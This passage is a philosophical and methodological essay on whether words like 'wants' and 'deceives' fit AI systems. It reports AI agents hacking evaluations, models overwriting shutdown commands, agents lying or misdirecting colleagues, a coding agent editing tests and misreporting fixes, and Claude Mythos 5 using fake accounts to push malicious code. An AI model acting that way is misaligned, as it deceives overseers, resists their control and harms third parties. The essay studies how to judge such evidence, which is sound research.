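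Dennett replied that the stance excludes things whose behaviour it does not help us predict. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it will not move, but everyone knew that already. He accepted the thermostat as the simplest possible case, but thought that "the room is too cold" was too much to ascribe to it, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other uses would fit its internal states, until they could sensibly be about only the heat in this room. Dennett saw no "magic moment" in this progression that separates believers from everything else. Anyone who thinks there must be a sharp line will remain unsatisfied, but can still agree with McCarthy that ascribing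 beliefs to a thermostat is of modest benefit.

### One desire for a chatbot

Frankish (2024) applied the stance to chatbots in *What are large language models doing?* He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where a fan should go to see the town where her favourite author was married. Every answer was consistent with the first. Frankish argues that an observer could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial, however, the model placed the wedding in Paris, so the belief was less stable than it appears from the transcript.

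Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires. People inform, warn and comfort one another because they have needs that they cannot meet alone. He sees no such needs in a language model, so he ascribes only one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, the model named Berdychiv because that was a good move in that game, and it was not trying to inform anyone. Frankish considered ascribing a desire to predict the next word instead, but an observer would then need such detailed beliefs about word sequences that the intentional stance would have no real advantage over the design stance.

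To the objection that people are only playing the chat game too, Frankish replies that human talk is connected to much other behaviour, and that making sense of all of it takes many more desires. This reply limits his conclusion to systems that only talk. A coding agent also edits files and runs programs, and the difference between wanting to pass the tests and wanting a working program shows up in those actions. Frankish's standard of predictive usefulness could therefore justify ascribing such goals to an agent, even if it has no needs.

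### Can the stance predict well and still be wrong?

Searle's more serious objection rests on a distinction he drew in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. "Intentionality" here means being about something, as a thirsty person's desire is about water. People also say that a lawn is thirsty, because it behaves a little like something that wants water, but the lawn has no desire. A chatbot's beliefs might be like the lawn's thirst, however well they help us predict its answers. Dennett thought that separating real believers from merely convenient cases was an endless task unless someone settled it by decree. Searle did offer a criterion. He held that brains produce minds through their biology and that running a program is not enough. More evidence about behaviour cannot settle the matter, because the two sides can agree about all of it. But someone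 who accepts Searle's view can still say that the coding agent "wants" a pass, as long as they make clear that they mean the word as-if.

In 1981 Ned Block objected to any theory that judges minds by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, it finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. An observer could predict its replies by ascribing beliefs to it, yet the machine only looks things up. The usual answer is that nobody could build it. If there were only ten sensible choices for each word, a 100-word conversation could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A real system has to produce its replies from something far more compact, and Dennett argued that this severely constrains how a genuine believer works inside. Block's machine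 need only be possible in principle to count against defining belief as predictable behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that predictable behaviour is good evidence of belief in machines that people can actually build.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character. In a game of twenty questions, for instance, the model may never settle on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Thompson, in *Source*, quotes a related argument that a model can write vivid dialogue for Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without anyone concluding that it has re-created them, and that a "helpful AI chatbot" is one more character in a script.

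A defender of the stance can accept this and apply the stance to the character. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly applies it to a single interaction with the model. The stance also gives the right result in twenty questions. If the model had a particular object in mind, it should give the same answer the second time, and when it does not, the observer should withdraw the claim that it had one in mind. Shanahan and colleagues also pointed out that role play does not make a system's actions harmless. The shop's bill, for example, is wrong even if the agent was only playing a careless programmer.

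The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raises a more practical worry in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026). She agrees that any line between real and convenient beliefs is arbitrary, but thinks people are bad at noticing when they have "slipped from reasoning 'as if' to projecting". McCarthy was mostly defending a way to debug programs that nobody was likely to mistake for people. A suicidal person may now talk to a model that sounds as though it fully understands the situation, and assuming that it does may be dangerous. Hullman suggests labels such as "so-called reasoning" for the text that models produce before an answer.

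The best reply is a rule Frankish takes from Dennett, to ascribe no more than the predictions require. To say that the chatbot understands a suicidal person is to predict, among other things, that it will notice what a good friend would. If it often misses such things, the intentional stance itself gives a reason not to use the word. The rule helps researchers more than users, because someone in distress is not going to test predictions. Hou and colleagues found that one session of reading anthropomorphic articles changed few opinions, but that is little reassurance here, since their participants had not spent months confiding in a chatbot.

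### Feeling and moral status

Taking the intentional stance toward a system does not justify conclusions about what it feels or how people ought to treat it, so anyone arguing that an AI system can suffer needs other evidence. Dennett wrote that people treat chess computers as intentional systems independently of whether the machines are conscious or belong to the community of moral agents. A player can ascribe to the computer a desire to keep its queen without supposing that it would be upset to lose it. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time for a similar reason, and thought that machines could behave intelligently without love or hate. By 1983 he was warning against building robots that people could feel sorry for, in a passage that Hullman quotes.

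### The quarrel over the Associated Press rule

The argument reached newsrooms in 2026. In August, PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that someone on Bluesky had asked the Associated Press (AP), whose style guide many news organisations follow, to ban "hallucinate" as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". On 23 September, the AP Stylebook went further in a post on X. It wrote, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," and told writers to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. Like Bender and Inie, the AP wanted writers to describe what a system does and to mention the people involved.

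Journalists had spent the summer writing about AI agents "going rogue". In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

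*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects angry replies to the AP from people at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can independently solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. That is a good argument for "think", if thinking means solving problems, but it doesn't support "feel". The AP had put four verbs into one sentence, but the intentional stance supports some better than others, because an observer can test "want" and much of "understand" against a system's behaviour, whereas "feel" usually refers to experience.

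Anika Collier Navaroli defended the AP in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). She described a child in her family who connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and room number. She wrote that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, and attributed the child's success to skill at spotting patterns and "a ton of motivation". This is an effective reply to melodrama, but "motivation" is itself a psychological word. METR's finding is awkward to express without such words, because agents that want to know how a test is scored will look in different places from agents that want the answers.

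Navaroli's argument about responsibility is stronger. She argues that anthropomorphic language hides the flaws and limits that people have designed into these systems, and a story about agents going rogue can easily leave out the company that built and tested them. Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, adds that such language can exaggerate the threat. A reporter can avoid both problems and still include the motive by writing that OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

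Henry Shevlin, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote. In 2019 he and Halina had urged care partly because journalists and policymakers might miss a word's technical sense. Asking for care is consistent with opposing a ban, but he now has more confidence in readers than he did then. The film review is weak support for that confidence, because viewers know Optimus Prime is fictional, while someone reading about a real agent may not know whether the reporter means "wants" literally.

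## What evidence a claim of deception or wanting needs

Someone who says a model deceived a user may mean that it said something false, that it said something at odds with its own information, or that it spoke in order to cause a false belief. These claims need different evidence. Suppose the coding agent that changed the shop's billing test also tells the programmer that it has corrected the rounding. The programmer can show this is false by running the program. To show that it conflicts with the agent's information, someone has to read the agent's log and find, for example, that the agent opened the program after its edit and the faulty line was still there. Even then, the agent may have written the sentence only because reports on finished work usually contain one like it. To test whether the agent was trying to mislead the programmer, an investigator could tell the agent that the programmer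 has already read the program. If the agent makes the claim just as often when the programmer wouldn't believe it, an aim to mislead is a poor explanation.

An agent can also mislead people without saying anything false. If it reports only that the test now passes, the programmer will probably conclude that the bill is right. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) calls it misdirection when framing or omission leads a listener to believe something false that the speaker never stated.

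Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They use a scale from research on animals to distinguish it from simpler kinds. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without understanding what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that keeps whining is probably acting from habit. They group the dog with a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

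"Wants" can similarly refer to an outcome, a tendency or a goal. One edited test is an outcome. If the agent edits tests in many tasks, it has a tendency, which may still be a habit tied to one kind of file. If it has a goal, we should also be able to predict what it does when its usual method is blocked, as with the locked test file. The evidence for a goal is therefore that the agent acts differently, but towards the same result, across a set of changed circumstances.

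Evidence of deception or wanting is harder to gather for a language model than for an animal. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good first guesses at what an animal wants, and an observer who knows what it wants can work out what it believes from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable list for language models, so the observer has to infer the goal and the belief together from the same behaviour. They doubt that "reduce training error" belongs on such a list, because evolution favours animals that leave many descendants even though animals do not think about that in particular.

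### Lessons from the ape-language studies

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI schemes when it pursues unwanted goals covertly and strategically. In the best-known ape study, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excitement about the ape research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange, and he may have learned only that signing a lot brought food.

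Summerfield and colleagues found four similar faults in the scheming literature, including reliance on anecdote. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had posed as a blind person to get a worker hired through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Some studies also lack controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The result is equally consistent with a model that hides its abilities and one that follows instructions.

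The remaining faults are weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. Summerfield and colleagues say the field has no agreed account of what would count as evidence of scheming, so a frightening story can take the place of a theory. They also object to the claim that models "know when they are being evaluated" when the evidence comes from showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. Success at this task doesn't show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself, just as a program's ability to tell indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't show that it can tell whether its own computer is indoors.

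These criticisms do not apply to every study. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a chess program, though they object that the same study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks. They also do not deny that models might scheme. AI researchers can correct these faults more easily than Terrace's colleagues could, because they can rerun a model from the same starting point with one sentence changed, as often as their budget allows, which was impossible with Nim.

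### What a result allows researchers to say

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) sets out three kinds of evidence for claims about human-like failures such as deception. The table applies them to the billing agent.

| Evidence | Example of a claim it supports | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | In this test, the agent reports repairs it has not made in a certain share of runs. | Monitoring, further study and disclosure |
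| Functional | Programmers who read its reports approve more faulty bills, across varied tasks and wordings. | Limits on deployment, or regulation |
| Causal | The agent makes these reports because a passing test earns a reward, and stops when it does not. | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

A study can provide causal evidence without first showing any harm. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 for models' refusals of harmful requests. They found a pattern in the internal activity of several models that seemed to produce refusals. When they removed it, the models complied with the requests, and their general abilities stayed about the same. Gupta and colleagues hold that claims about intent need causal evidence. They complain that when researchers use words such as "deception" only to describe behaviour, readers often assume the researchers have provided that evidence.

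Even descriptions of behaviour can be unreliable. In work on emergent misalignment, researchers train a model further on narrow material, such as insecure computer code, and it starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A second language model usually scores the answers, and those beyond a threshold count as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different versions of the scoring model and varied whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two papers could therefore report rates that differ more than threefold even if their models behaved identically.

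A rate of misaligned answers also needs a baseline. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar material, 4.52% did. A researcher who finds a rate of 6% after training on harmful material has therefore not yet shown that the harmful content caused it.

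Their audit of DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for measuring deception, found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the ground truth needed to judge the answer. DeceptionBench had reported that human reviewers agreed with its labels 97.1% of the time. But without the relevant facts, a reviewer cannot establish even that the model said something false, and two reviewers may agree because the answer sounds evasive to both.

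Looking inside a model with a deception probe does not necessarily avoid the difficulty. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to tell honest from deceptive answers by the model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes on answers they had labelled honest, including sarcasm, wrong answers given on request, speech in the role of a medieval peasant, and a translation of someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged such answers as deceptive, which suggests that they respond to features associated with deception. The peasant example is less clear than the translation, because researchers disagree about whether a model playing a character is being honest. A probe with many false alarms might still help a developer choose which conversations to read, but its alarm is weak evidence that a model meant to deceive.

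Gupta and colleagues say they do not reject anthropomorphic framing. They accept that words such as "deception" help researchers see what to look for, but want each study to define them. For example, a study might count as deception any false statement that increases a model's reward while the model has access to the correct information. This definition requires the statement to benefit the model, but researchers would still have to vary the reward to learn whether the model made the statement because of it.

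They also consider the objection that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, since the tobacco industry, among others, used calls for more research to delay regulation. They answer that people can act on weak evidence if they describe it as weak. A developer does not need to prove that an agent intends to mislead before checking its reports.

### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

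Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models worked through a series of maths problems and were told partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Schlatter and colleagues investigated such behaviour as self-preservation. On that reading, the model sabotages the command because it wants to keep running.

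Another explanation is that the instructions were unclear. The model had been asked to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it finishing them, without being told which request mattered more. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a similar conflict with a harmless subject. A model instructed to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may switch between the two, and nobody would see that as evidence of a threat to humanity.

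Researchers can distinguish confusion from a desire to keep running by telling the model explicitly that the shutdown takes priority, even if problems remain unsolved. A model that was only confused should then allow the shutdown, whereas one that wants to keep running still has the same reason to resist. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the behaviour in 2025 and, according to Gupta and colleagues, traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

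Resistance that continues despite a clear instruction would still not establish self-preservation, because the model might want only to finish the problems. An experimenter could test this by ordering the shutdown after the last problem is done. Another test is to leave the model running but threaten to stop a different program that it needs for the task. A model that protects the other program as readily as itself is probably protecting the task. Resistance is a problem for the engineer who has to switch the system off, whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may resolve confusion but would do little about a goal of staying on.

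### Why some researchers keep the words

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can describe strategic deception without beliefs and intentions, because an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. One model might fail a test of its abilities because it cannot answer the questions, while another fails deliberately because it expects a low score to get it released. Their answers may be identical, but developers worry about the second model because of what it believes about the test and what it is trying to bring about. Smith and colleagues accept that researchers could instead count false statements, or measure whether a model behaves differently when it is more obvious that it is being tested. They think this may be more fruitful in practice, but would not call the result a deception detector.

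Smith and colleagues understand beliefs through Dennett's intentional stance, but their paper is largely about how hard it is to establish what a model believes. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and is questioned by the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze. The answer would count as dishonest on MASK, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction.

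A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it did not. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answers were mistakes rather than lies. An experimenter who assumed it still believed it was Gemini would have counted those answers as deception.

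Taraz and colleagues provide a better test in a simulated company, where four employees leave AI agents to divide up the week's work. Alice and Carol have each said in private messages that they will not work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. The agents are told to keep confidences, and another agent presses them for reasons. Nobody tells the agents to lie. Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those 135, 41 made claims that contradicted messages they had read, another 66 misdirected their colleagues, and 28 did neither.

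Twenty of the 41 noted in their written reasoning that the claim was false before they made it, which is stronger evidence than the contradiction alone. In 18 of those cases, the agent then gave reasons to dismiss its doubt. One reasoned that calling Carol a strong candidate for a task would contradict the evidence, but later decided that the claim was "not a lie". Taraz and colleagues leave intent out of their labels partly because the reasoning fluctuates and may not reflect what produced the message.

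The most persuasive evidence of an aim to mislead comes from a version of the experiment with a control. Alice's agent could accept a 4 p.m. meeting with a colleague, George, and cite it as the reason she could not meet Bob at the only time he was free. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in eight of ten runs. When the experimenters removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked George to move the meeting. The excuse was true, so a search for false statements would have missed it. The comparison shows that the agents treated the meeting as fixed when they had a motive to.

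Taraz and colleagues defend words such as "goal" because they help with prediction. They say that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who does not. They don't claim that the agent has the mental states a person would have. Their defence would be stronger if they compared this forecast with a simpler one, such as that the agent will keep doing what it has done so far. The word "goal" is justified if inferring a goal also helps predict changes of tactic, such as an agent switching excuses when a colleague disproves the first.

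This standard overlaps with Gupta and colleagues'. Their causal evidence can come from inside the model or from behaviour that keeps serving the same objective when the experimenter changes the incentives. A defender of the intentional stance would look for that behaviour too.

### What did Mythos 5 take to be real?

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a test in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a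 real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. This matters because a model that believed the maintainer was part of the test would resemble Gemini playing the secret service agent.

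AISI's researchers replayed the scenario in simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

If a belief that the targets were simulated had been driving the attacks, Mythos 5 should have held back in the situations where it said that real people would be harmed. Its answers are not conclusive, because a belief that a model expresses in one context may not carry over to another, as Smith and colleagues found with Gemini. The replays also really were simulations, so a model that suspected this while attacking would have been right. However, the replays do show that the model's statement that it was in a simulation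 is a poor excuse for the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a replay that the models do not recognise as a test.

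*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the original runs and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The word "dishonesty" is well supported. The accounts did not belong to separate people, Mythos 5 had created them itself, and their only purpose in the attack was to make the maintainer think that other people wanted the code accepted. "Severe" is harder to justify as a judgement of the model's motives, because lying to a person is worse than bluffing a character in an exercise, and nobody has established which Mythos 5 thought it was doing.
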